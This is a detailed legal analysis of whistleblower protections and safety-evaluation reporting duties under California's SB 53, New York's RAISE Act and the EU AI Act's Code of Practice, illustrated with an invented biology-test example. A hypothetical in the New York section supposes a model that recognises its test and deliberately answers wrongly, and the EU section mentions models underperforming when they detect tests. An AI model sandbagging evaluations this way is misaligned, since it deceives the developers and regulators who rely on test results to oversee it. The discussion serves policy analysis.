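SB 53's employee protections are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the California Labor Code. They work alongside section 1102.5, an older provision that protects employees in every industry who report a breach of the law. The table compares section 1107.1, as enacted, with the summary of section 1102.5 in the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

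| | Section 1107.1 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Covered employees of a frontier developer | Any employee |
| What they must have reasonable cause to believe | That the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53's transparency rules | That someone has violated the law, which now includes SB 53 |
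| Whom they can tell | The Attorney General; a federal authority; someone with authority over them; another covered employee who can investigate, discover or correct the problem | A government or law enforcement agency; someone with authority over them; another employee who can investigate, discover or correct the problem; a public body holding an inquiry |

A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it is unclear how many people that includes. The Labor Code's list of incidents is slightly longer than the one that governs reports to Cal OES, because it includes a theft of model weights even if the theft causes only a loss of property. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone who works on information security could therefore be covered. On a narrow reading, only the part of the safety team that deals with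 catastrophic risks would qualify, and an engineer who maintains the software that grades a biology test might not.

Section 1102.5 makes that uncertainty less serious. Because SB 53 makes the frontier AI framework binding, breaking a promise in it is now a violation that any employee can report. For example, if a developer promised to read test transcripts but skips this to meet a launch date, any employee may tell the Attorney General. Any employee can also report a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, a transparency report that lacks a required summary, or a critical safety incident that the developer has kept from Cal OES.

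Only covered employees may report a danger when nobody has broken the law. They do not have to prove that the danger exists, but it must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines using thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this will discourage people from reporting, because nobody can calculate such figures for a new kind of risk. It also notes that a danger likely to kill 49 people would not count. The definition also excludes cyberattacks that a human directs. An employee who found that a test had badly understated how much a model helps human hackers could not report this as a danger, however much damage the hackers might do, and would instead have to find a false statement or a broken promise in the framework.

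Section 1107.1 also leaves Cal OES off its list of recipients, even though Cal OES receives the developers' own incident reports. Section 1102.5 allows reports of violations to any government agency, so a covered employee can go to Cal OES about a violation, but not about a danger that breaks no law.

### The internal channel and the burden of proof

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a way to report concerns to the company anonymously. It must send the person reporting a monthly update on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report. If an employee reports that tests are being rushed to meet a launch date, the board should therefore hear about it from someone other than the executives who set the date, though a quarterly briefing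 could come well after the launch.

In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only one company, OpenAI, that was publicly known to meet the definition of a large frontier developer. Other companies may have trained models with enough computing power to qualify without publishing how much they used.

Anonymity may give employees little protection in practice. If only five people know that a developer has rerun a test, the company can quickly guess which of them reported it, and SB 53 does not forbid it to try. An employee may use the channel on a good-faith belief, but section 1107.1 forbids retaliation only if the employee had reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who reports an honest suspicion on thin evidence has therefore used the channel properly, but may have no claim under that section if the company identifies and punishes them.

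An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Suppose a developer dismisses a tester two months after the tester reported a skipped evaluation. The tester must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the tester anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The rule helps employees, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that campaigns for people inside AI companies, notes that the first step is hard for someone who cannot see the company's internal messages.

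A court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. When deciding whether to issue the order, the court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. A tester who wins can recover legal fees, but it is less clear what else they can recover. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, expects long disputes because SB 53 does not mention back pay or compensatory damages, while the Institute for Law & AI assumes that a successful employee would receive damages.

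California's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million applies to breaches of the transparency rules but not to retaliation, so the maximum penalty for leaving a summary out of a transparency report is a hundred times the maximum for firing the person who pointed out the omission. Damages and bad publicity may well deter a company more than either penalty.

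### The OpenAI accounts under these rules

If SB 53 had applied to OpenAI in May 2024, it would not have protected an employee who spoke to the Washington Post, because a newspaper is not a permitted recipient under either section. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent.

The same employee would have had difficulty making a report to the Attorney General. A member of the preparedness team would have been a covered employee under any reading of the law, but could hardly have claimed a specific and substantial danger while expecting the model to pass its tests. A violation would also have been hard to identify. OpenAI says the team finished the tests, and finishing them in a week would breach a framework only if the framework required more time.

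SB 53's ban on false statements might have applied. It covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including what a spokesperson tells a reporter. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that "didn't cut corners" was materially false could have reported it. But a court might easily see the phrase as a good-faith opinion, especially as Held acknowledged in the same statement that the launch had been stressful for staff.

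An employee would have had more to report in 2025. If a developer's framework promises to test each new model with fine-tuning, and the developer does so only for old ones, any employee can report the breach. If the framework says that the developer uses fine-tuning where appropriate, there is probably no breach. A transparency report that presents a checkpoint's scores as those of the released model could also be misleading if the two models differ in ways that matter. An employee who had compared them would have reasonable cause to report the problem.

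An employee also has to know what the company promised. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete in April 2025 that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". SB 53 makes it easier for staff to learn what the company promised, because they can now read the framework on its website, but it doesn't help them see what other teams have done.

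OpenAI's old exit agreement would now be partly unlawful. A frontier developer may not make a contract that prevents a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, and cancelling someone's equity for doing so would presumably count as retaliation. But SB 53 does not stop a company from asking staff to promise not to criticise it in public, a practice the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted to end. Section 1107.1 also refers to employees but doesn't mention former ones, so a person who has already left might have to argue that it applies to them.

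### The biology test and the people who might report it

In the invented biology example, a software fault cut off the model's answers, and the developer published a score of 30% that should have been 58%. Whether the law protects an employee who reports this depends largely on when they do it.

Suppose an engineer notices before the release that the answers stop mid-sentence and tells a manager. At this point nobody has violated SB 53. The engineer has found a bug and may have no reason to think that the model could help someone kill more than 50 people. The law therefore gives the least protection before the release, when a report would do the most good. In most companies this won't matter, because reporting bugs is part of an engineer's job and managers are glad to hear of them. But it matters if the launch is two days away and the manager doesn't want to hear about a problem.

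The warning still has a legal effect. The exception to the ban on false statements requires that publishing the 30% was reasonable, and the developer will struggle to show this once an engineer has explained why the figure is wrong. If the developer publishes it anyway, the engineer has a suspected violation to report and is much better protected than before. It would therefore be wise for the engineer to put the first warning in writing.

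Six weeks after release, the rerun gives 58%. If the developer then ignores a promise in its framework to add stronger safeguards above 50%, any employee can report the breach.

If the developer adds the safeguards but leaves the 30% figure on its website, it is an open question whether it is still making a false statement. The employee can probably still report it safely, because Section 1102.5 requires reasonable cause to believe there is a violation. A belief supported by a respectable legal argument ought to meet that standard, even if a court later rejects the argument. Such a report might also lead to the court case that settles the question.

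The developer could also add the safeguards and change 30% to 58% without announcing the correction. There would then be no danger and probably no violation. An employee who believes customers should know they relied on a wrong score for six weeks would not be protected for disclosing the error.

Both sections protect employees but not contractors. Developers often use contractors to run evaluations and to attack their models in search of weaknesses. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who has worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that they are an employee.

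Outside testing firms are in a similar position. Section 1102.5 probably protects their staff against their own employer, but nothing in SB 53 stops an annoyed developer from giving the next contract to another firm. The people who spoke to the Financial Times included third-party testers, according to JikGuard. In the biology example, an outside firm that scored the model at 57% would be among the first to suspect the published figure, but it would have a commercial reason to keep quiet.

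### The dispute over who should qualify

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as all employees. The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators narrowed this to "covered employees" between 2 and 5 September 2025, a few weeks before the governor signed the bill. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the newspaper that he could not recall the details.

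Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, explained the change by saying that if too many people could claim protection, more of them might take unfair advantage of it. He added that the sponsors took seriously the companies' fears for their trade secrets. The trade secrets argument is weaker because SB 53 protects reports to officials and to the company, but not to the press, and reports to the state from covered employees are exempt from public records requests. A contractor who told the Attorney General about a faulty test would not be revealing it to a competitor. Wider coverage might produce more reports and more lawsuits, some of them unfounded, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative says that the much broader European rules have not overwhelmed companies with reports.

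The San Francisco Public Press also makes the more serious accusation that SB 53 mostly protects employees only after a safety problem has caused death or injury. This seems to be a misreading. Most of the critical safety incidents listed in the law require harm, but the list determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. A covered employee may report a violation, or a danger even if it has not yet hurt anyone. When the newspaper asked Wiener whether the law protects people who speak up before any harm occurs, he said he thought it would be "before or after", and the text supports him. Luskin treats the list much as the newspaper does.

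The newspaper also quotes Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, who says a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause. She overstates the standard, which is reasonable cause to believe, but someone who has seen a suspicious test score would still find it hard to decide whether it points to a catastrophe.

A stronger criticism of SB 53 comes from comparing it with laws in other industries. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways have for years protected employees and contractors who report unsafe practices that may be legal, and that California's own health care law does too, although Wiener called such protection a bold new step. None of these laws has a threshold like SB 53's. An expert panel convened by Newsom appears to have left open whether to protect contractors, since the passages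 that the AI Whistleblower Initiative quotes from its report describe benefits and costs on each side. The newspaper, however, says that the panel recommended protecting them in June 2025.

The Institute for Law & AI judges the protections more favorably, calling them a partial success. Its account is the more accurate of the two on evaluation flaws because it gives due weight to every employee's right to report a violation of SB 53. That right covers the engineer who maintains the grading software, even if the engineer is not a covered employee. But the right is less useful when a developer promises little in its framework, because staff then have fewer violations to report.

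### Use of the channels, and the federal bill

Employees can use these rights only if they know about them and trust whoever receives their reports. In 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative described early results from its survey of people working at frontier AI companies. Respondents were often unaware of their rights, and very few trusted the government to handle a complex report quickly and knowledgeably. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the company's whistleblowing procedures. The group published no figures, and people with worries were probably more likely to answer, so the survey is weak evidence of how common these views are.

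SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either with notices in the workplace or in writing at least once a year. Developers do not have to tell anyone else, so an engineer outside the covered group may not learn that section 1102.5 applies to breaches of the developer's framework. The AI Whistleblower Initiative would prefer to test employees' knowledge of their rights, requiring 90% of a random sample to answer 80% of the questions correctly.

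The group also reports that OpenAI and Meta had public channels for raising concerns before SB 53 passed. The law requires large frontier developers to have an internal channel but not to publish the policy that governs it. A company therefore doesn't have to disclose who reads the reports (possibly its own lawyers) or how it protects the people who make them.

Outsiders cannot tell how often employees used the internal channels in 2026, because companies have to share those reports only with their own officers and directors. The Attorney General may share covered employees' reports with the officials who can receive incident reports, but the public cannot obtain them on request. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must report each year to the Legislature and the Governor on the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. Like Cal OES's annual report on incidents, this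 report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and it must also protect the employees' confidentiality. It does not have to count reports that other employees make under section 1102.5 alone.

It is also uncertain what the Attorney General can do with a report of a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI finds no clear mandate to intervene. The Attorney General could at least write to the developer to ask about the danger, which might lead the company to look at its transcripts again.

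The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in Congress in May 2025, would go further than SB 53. It was still a proposal when Luskin described it that October. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a possible AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith, without requiring a minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. It would also void agreements that force employees to take disputes to private arbitration, while SB 53 permits such agreements.

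Under that bill, the former staff who signed the 2024 letter would not have to argue that they still count as employees, and contractors who run tests could bring their own claims. But a rushed or faulty test is not obviously a security vulnerability or a violation. A contractor who found the cut-off answers in the biology test might still have to persuade a court that Congress meant the law to cover wrong scores.

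## New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, copies most of California's SB 53 almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report incidents sooner than in California, and a new state office can write rules about what they report. The Act does not protect whistleblowers, but an older New York law covers some people whom California leaves out.

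The New York legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the December text and replaces it with one modelled on California's law.

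### What the amendment removed

Some of the deleted provisions might have exposed faulty tests. The December text required large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their safety protocols, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. In the invented biology example, an auditor who asked for the test records would have had a fair chance of noticing the cut-off answers that lowered the score from 58% to 30%. The final Act only requires developers to describe how they use third parties, whereas Illinois will require audits from the start of 2027.

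The earlier text also defined reportable incidents more broadly. According to Mondaq, they included events that demonstrably increased the risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer might have had to report learning that it had released a model with safeguards chosen for a weaker one. The final Act uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm.

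The original bill would also have let the Attorney General see the unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final Act, like SB 53, gives officials no routine access to what a developer redacts. Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* describes a version that barred retaliation against employees who made disclosures and required employers to tell staff about their rights, but the final Act contains neither provision.

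The legislature also dropped a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban appears in the superseded text on CounselStack, a legal database. Its removal matters less for evaluation flaws, because a developer that believed its 30% score would have seen no such risk.

### The same reports, with a more detailed framework

The Act uses SB 53's size thresholds and applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it can cover companies based elsewhere. Academic research at accredited New York universities is exempt.

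The RAISE Act requires transparency reports to contain the same summaries as in California, and it has the same ban on false or misleading statements. The biology developer would therefore have no clear duty in either state to publish a correction after the rerun.

The framework covers the same ten matters as California's, but New York requires large frontier developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists this requirement among the protections that go beyond California's. The Act penalizes failure to publish a compliant document, so New York's Attorney General could argue that a vague promise to test by appropriate methods is itself a breach. But a developer could still describe its thresholds at length without saying whether anyone reads the transcripts.

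| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the office agrees to |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
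| Annual reports on incidents begin | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

Only New York's Attorney General can sue for the penalties in the table, and only against large frontier developers.

### What starts the 72-hour clock

New York's RAISE Act specifies when its reporting deadline starts more precisely than SB 53, which counts from discovery without defining the word. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred or of learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has.

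The statute joins these two triggers with "or" and does not specify that the earlier one counts. Counting from the earlier one is still the natural reading, since a company normally learns the facts before it reaches a conclusion, and the second trigger would otherwise have little effect. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act: 2027 Requirements and Compliance Guide* (2026) advises companies not to assume they can wait for an investigation to finish.

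Suppose the model in the biology example failed its test on purpose, and that this deception qualifies as a critical safety incident. On 1 March, an engineer finds transcripts in which the model recognises the test and decides to answer wrongly. On 15 March, a company committee accepts that the failure was deliberate. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on 15 March and has until 30 March to report it. In New York, the transcripts probably supported a reasonable belief on 1 March that an incident had occurred, so the report was due on 4 March.

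The developer might reply that an engineer had learned the facts but the company had not. The Act doesn't specify whose knowledge counts, and a company could exploit that by giving staff only a slow way to escalate concerns. A company that never reads its transcripts may not learn the facts at all.

Like California, New York requires a warning within 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent danger. This warning does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which cites the new office's website.

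The shorter deadline does not affect the original version of the biology example, because the software fault is not a critical safety incident under either state's law.

### An office that can write rules

The new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), belongs to the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. Large frontier developers pay its costs. DIGIT may adopt rules to implement the Act, and it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples are reporting on the aftermath of an incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office.

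This power could eventually create the biggest difference between how New York and California treat the biology example. DIGIT could require a developer to publish a correction within ten days of learning that a score in its transparency report was wrong. It could also require summaries to state details such as how many attempts the model had and what share of transcripts staff read. In California, either change would probably need a new statute.

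Developers would have some grounds to resist such rules. They could argue that "may consider" lets the office study new requirements but not impose them, though a section on rulemaking authority would be a strange place to say that. They could also point out that the examples concern incidents and frameworks more than test results, but the list is expressly not exhaustive. A stronger objection is that a rule cannot change the Act's own definition of a critical safety incident, which would defeat any attempt to make a wrong score count as one.

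DIGIT may share incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through a freedom-of-information request. A provision meant to exempt the internal-use summaries as well cites the wrong section. Someone might use that error to request the summaries, but the Act also requires DIGIT to restrict access to them, and a court would probably overlook the mistake.

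*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials could then check whether a developer had given New York and California the same account of an incident.

DIGIT's annual report must contain anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, as in California, but it can also include anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could therefore use it to warn that several developers' tests had the same software fault, without naming them. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* describes the report as public, although the Act only requires the office to send it to the governor and certain legislators.

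The office must also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered. Employees and outside researchers can then see which companies must publish and follow a framework, something that has been hard to establish in California.

### The older whistleblower law

The RAISE Act preserves rights and remedies under existing law. For whistleblowers, the most important of these is section 740 of the New York Labor Law, which forbids retaliation by employers in any industry. It protects current and former employees, as well as individual independent contractors. They may tell a supervisor or a public body about conduct they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, but there are exceptions, such as for imminent and serious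 danger.

Section 740 protects reports of dangers that break no law, and unlike SB 53, it does not restrict those reports to covered employees or catastrophic risks. A contractor who attacks a model to find weaknesses can therefore use it, as can a tester who has left the company.

In the biology example, suppose an engineer who maintains the grading software notices two days before launch that the answers stop mid-sentence. SB 53 might not protect a report at this stage. In New York, the engineer's job doesn't matter, but the engineer must still reasonably believe that there is a substantial and specific danger. That is hard to show, because a broken test proves only that nobody knows what the model can do.

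Whistleblowers are in a better position after the rerun gives 58%. If the developer keeps its ordinary safeguards, the engineer and a contractor who worked on the test both have good evidence of a danger. From January 2027, they could also report the developer's failure to keep a promise in its framework as a violation of the RAISE Act. But if the developer adds stronger safeguards and quietly corrects the score, an employee who tells customers about the old score is as exposed to retaliation as in California.

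Like SB 53, Section 740 does not protect disclosures to a newspaper and does little for outside testing firms that depend on developers for contracts.

The Bloomberg Government opinion article *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* calls California's SB 53 the "high-water mark" of state protection. It argues that other states' general laws may protect whistleblowers who report violations of state law, but are often a poor fit for the AI industry. New York's Section 740 is broader than that description suggests, and on paper it protects more people than SB 53 does. Its practical value may be smaller, because a tester working in San Francisco probably could not rely on a New York employment law.

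In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged people with inside knowledge of AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal. They can report anonymously, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), but they still have to rely on laws such as section 740 for protection against retaliation.

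### Preparations in late 2026

The RAISE Act's duties do not begin until January 2027, so no developer has had to publish a transparency report or disclose an incident under it. As a result, there is no evidence yet on whether the Act exposes evaluation flaws.

Infobae reported that New York opened its registration portal on 10 November. To register, large frontier developers must give the state their addresses, main owners and contact people, but they don't have to describe their models or tests. A developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

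The Department of Financial Services has told developers to file their summaries of internal-use risk within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review. Its guide, written in late November, mentions no draft rules. DIGIT may therefore start with only the statute's general wording on what a transparency report must contain.

The office is still hiring. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported on 21 September that its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. WRFA adds that department staff with expertise in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act, and that more full-time staff would join DIGIT within months. According to *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*, a Ukrainian news report from Finance.ua, the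 state had budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and a compliance team but had not announced how large the office would be.

On 17 November, James announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the Act (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026). Ten days later, her office was still looking for lawyers to staff it (Legal 500, *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States*, 2026). Lawyers can check whether a report arrived on time, but the unit would also need people with experience of AI evaluations to judge whether a biology score is plausible.

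That expertise may come from a new research centre at Binghamton University, which Hochul launched with $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. With enough access to the models, the centre could rerun developers' published tests and find errors that no company had reported.

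The federal government may also try to block the Act. President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. In September 2026, a White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation.

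## The EU Code of Practice and the AI Act

The European Union sets more detailed standards for AI safety tests than California or New York does. Developers that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to follow the code's testing standards, send the AI Office samples of each model's output, and revise their reports when an earlier assessment proves wrong. The developer in the invented biology example would therefore have to tell a regulator that its 30% score should have been 58%, though it might not have to tell anyone else.

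### A voluntary code for binding duties

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the rules cover any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

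Article 55 requires state-of-the-art testing without explaining what that involves, and the Code supplies the detail. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues contains ten commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it in July 2025 as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models.

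Companies subject to Article 55 must comply with it whether or not they sign the Code. A signatory can cite the Code as evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find a violation. Breaking a promise in the Code does not automatically break the law, so to fine a signatory, the Commission would have to show that it had violated the AI Act itself. California law, by contrast, directly requires large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks.

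The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025, xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter, and Meta said it would not sign the Code at all.

A developer that has not signed the Code can demonstrate compliance through "other appropriate methods", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the developer compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that the developer may receive more requests for information. A non-signatory could argue that five days of testing were enough, but it would have to account for the Code treating 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

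### Standards for rigour and elicitation

Signatories to the Code promise to run evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour". Results must be accurate within the test and free of faults in method (internal validity). They must also be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test (external validity), and others must be able to reproduce them.

The 30% score in the biology example lacks internal validity because the software cut off the model's answers. Samwald and colleagues list detailed inspection of the model's outputs as one way to demonstrate internal validity, but only as an example. A developer could instead rely on a large number of questions and a test of statistical significance, neither of which would have revealed the fault.

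Another passage addresses evaluation flaws more directly. It requires signatories to give their testing teams enough engineering support "to inspect model evaluation results to identify and fix software bugs" that could make a model look less capable than it is. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a comparable provision. Read strictly, though, the passage only requires developers to provide the staff and budget for an inspection, so a developer could argue that it had complied even if nobody opened the transcripts.

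Signatories must also use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to minimise the risk that a model underperforms in testing, whether because testers prompt it badly or because it detects the test and performs below its ability. They must at least match the elicitation skill of people who might misuse the model, and test it with the kinds of tools its users will have.

In 2025, OpenAI defended its limited use of fine-tuning by saying that no standard required it. The Code lists fine-tuning as an example of good elicitation, and a signatory would struggle to justify leaving it out if a likely attacker could fine-tune the model. The signatory would have a better excuse if it did not let customers fine-tune the model and guarded the weights well.

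Testing teams must also have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. OpenAI's preparedness team tested GPT-4o in one week in 2024. A member of the team said that a week was enough, and no outside rule at the time called for more. The Code gives 20 business days as an example, not a minimum, but an employee could now cite that figure when objecting to a rushed schedule.

Signatories must leave a safety margin when they compare a result with their limit for acceptable risk, partly to allow for weak elicitation. If the biology developer subtracted 10 points from its 50% threshold, it would need a score below 40% to release the model with ordinary safeguards. The faulty score of 30% would still pass. A 10-point margin can make up for a small error, but the software fault lowered the score by 28 points.

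### Independent testers and two exceptions

Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks. These evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, which could rule out a firm that gets most of its income from one company's contracts. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

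Under the Code, a developer may go without outside evaluators if it makes an adequate early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

A developer may also skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must normally have gone through a full risk assessment, but models on the market before the Code appeared can also qualify. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't increase the risk. The developer must also allow for measurement error and have no other reason to expect materially greater risk.

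This exception could hide the fault in the biology example. Suppose the developer's previous model scored 35% and the new one scores 30% because the software cuts off its answers. If the same software also lowers the new model's scores on the lightweight benchmarks, the developer could sincerely conclude that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one. It would then skip the outside test most likely to contradict the 30% score. A careful developer might wonder why a larger model scored lower than its predecessor, but it would have little incentive to investigate a result that saves it weeks of work.

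### What the Model Report contains

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the company must immediately send an interim version explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The full report must include:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would fail;
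- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how the developer ran and scored each test and elicited the model's abilities;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
- the access and resources that internal and outside testers received;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
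- the safeguards and their limitations.

The third item could expose the biology fault on its own. Suppose the test has 100 questions and the rerun differs only in that the software works properly. The score rose from 30% to 58%, so the fault must have spoiled at least 28 answers. If the developer picks five answers at random, there is about an 81% chance that at least one of them is spoiled. An official who read all five would probably notice a sentence that stops in the middle and could ask for more.

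Staff at the AI Office would have to read the samples. Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. These staff oversee many models, and each report may cover dozens of evaluations.

The developer must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations, including their results, for at least ten years after the model's release. This requirement does not expressly cover every transcript. But the AI Office can later ask for a larger set of random samples, and a developer that had deleted the transcripts could not supply them.

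### When an earlier test proves wrong

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". One of the Code's examples covers doubts about earlier evaluations.

That example covers developments that undermine the external validity of an evaluation, and also those that "for other reasons suggest that the systemic risk assessment conducted is materially inaccurate". The biology test's corrected score of 58% is clearly a development of the second kind. It fits the first kind less well, because the answers were cut off inside the test, which is a problem of internal validity. Even without the example, the developer's justification for the release no longer holds, because it relied on a score under 50%.

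The duty may begin before the rerun, because the developer needs only reasonable grounds, not proof. A single cut-off answer is probably a glitch, but an engineer who finds twenty has good reason to doubt the score. The developer cannot avoid the duty by postponing the rerun.

A smaller error may require an update, depending on the developer's safety margin. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the developer has promised to stay at least 10 points below it. If the rerun gives 45%, the result is still under the threshold but only by 5 points, so the original justification fails. If the rerun gives 33%, the justification holds and the developer could leave the report as it is.

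When an update is due, the developer must repeat the full risk assessment, though it need not redo the parts that are still sound. If the risks are no longer acceptable, it must reduce them before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. The updated report must include a log of what changed and why, so a signatory cannot quietly change 30% to 58% in its report to the AI Office, as it arguably could on its website under California law.

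The timetable is loose. The developer should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" of learning about the problem, and must give it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. A company could take months to approve an update and claim that a thorough reassessment required that long. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but this might not help, because models whose capabilities have not changed are exempt, and in the biology example only the measurement has changed.

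### Serious incidents and their deadlines

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

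Under Commitment 9 of the Code, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm, and is counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Result of the model's involvement | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
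| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A developer must report an incident if it knows its model caused the harm or thinks this reasonably likely. It must send further reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

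The Code sets a reporting deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them, and the Act's definition prevails where the two conflict. A developer could therefore argue that an intrusion that did little damage is not a serious incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

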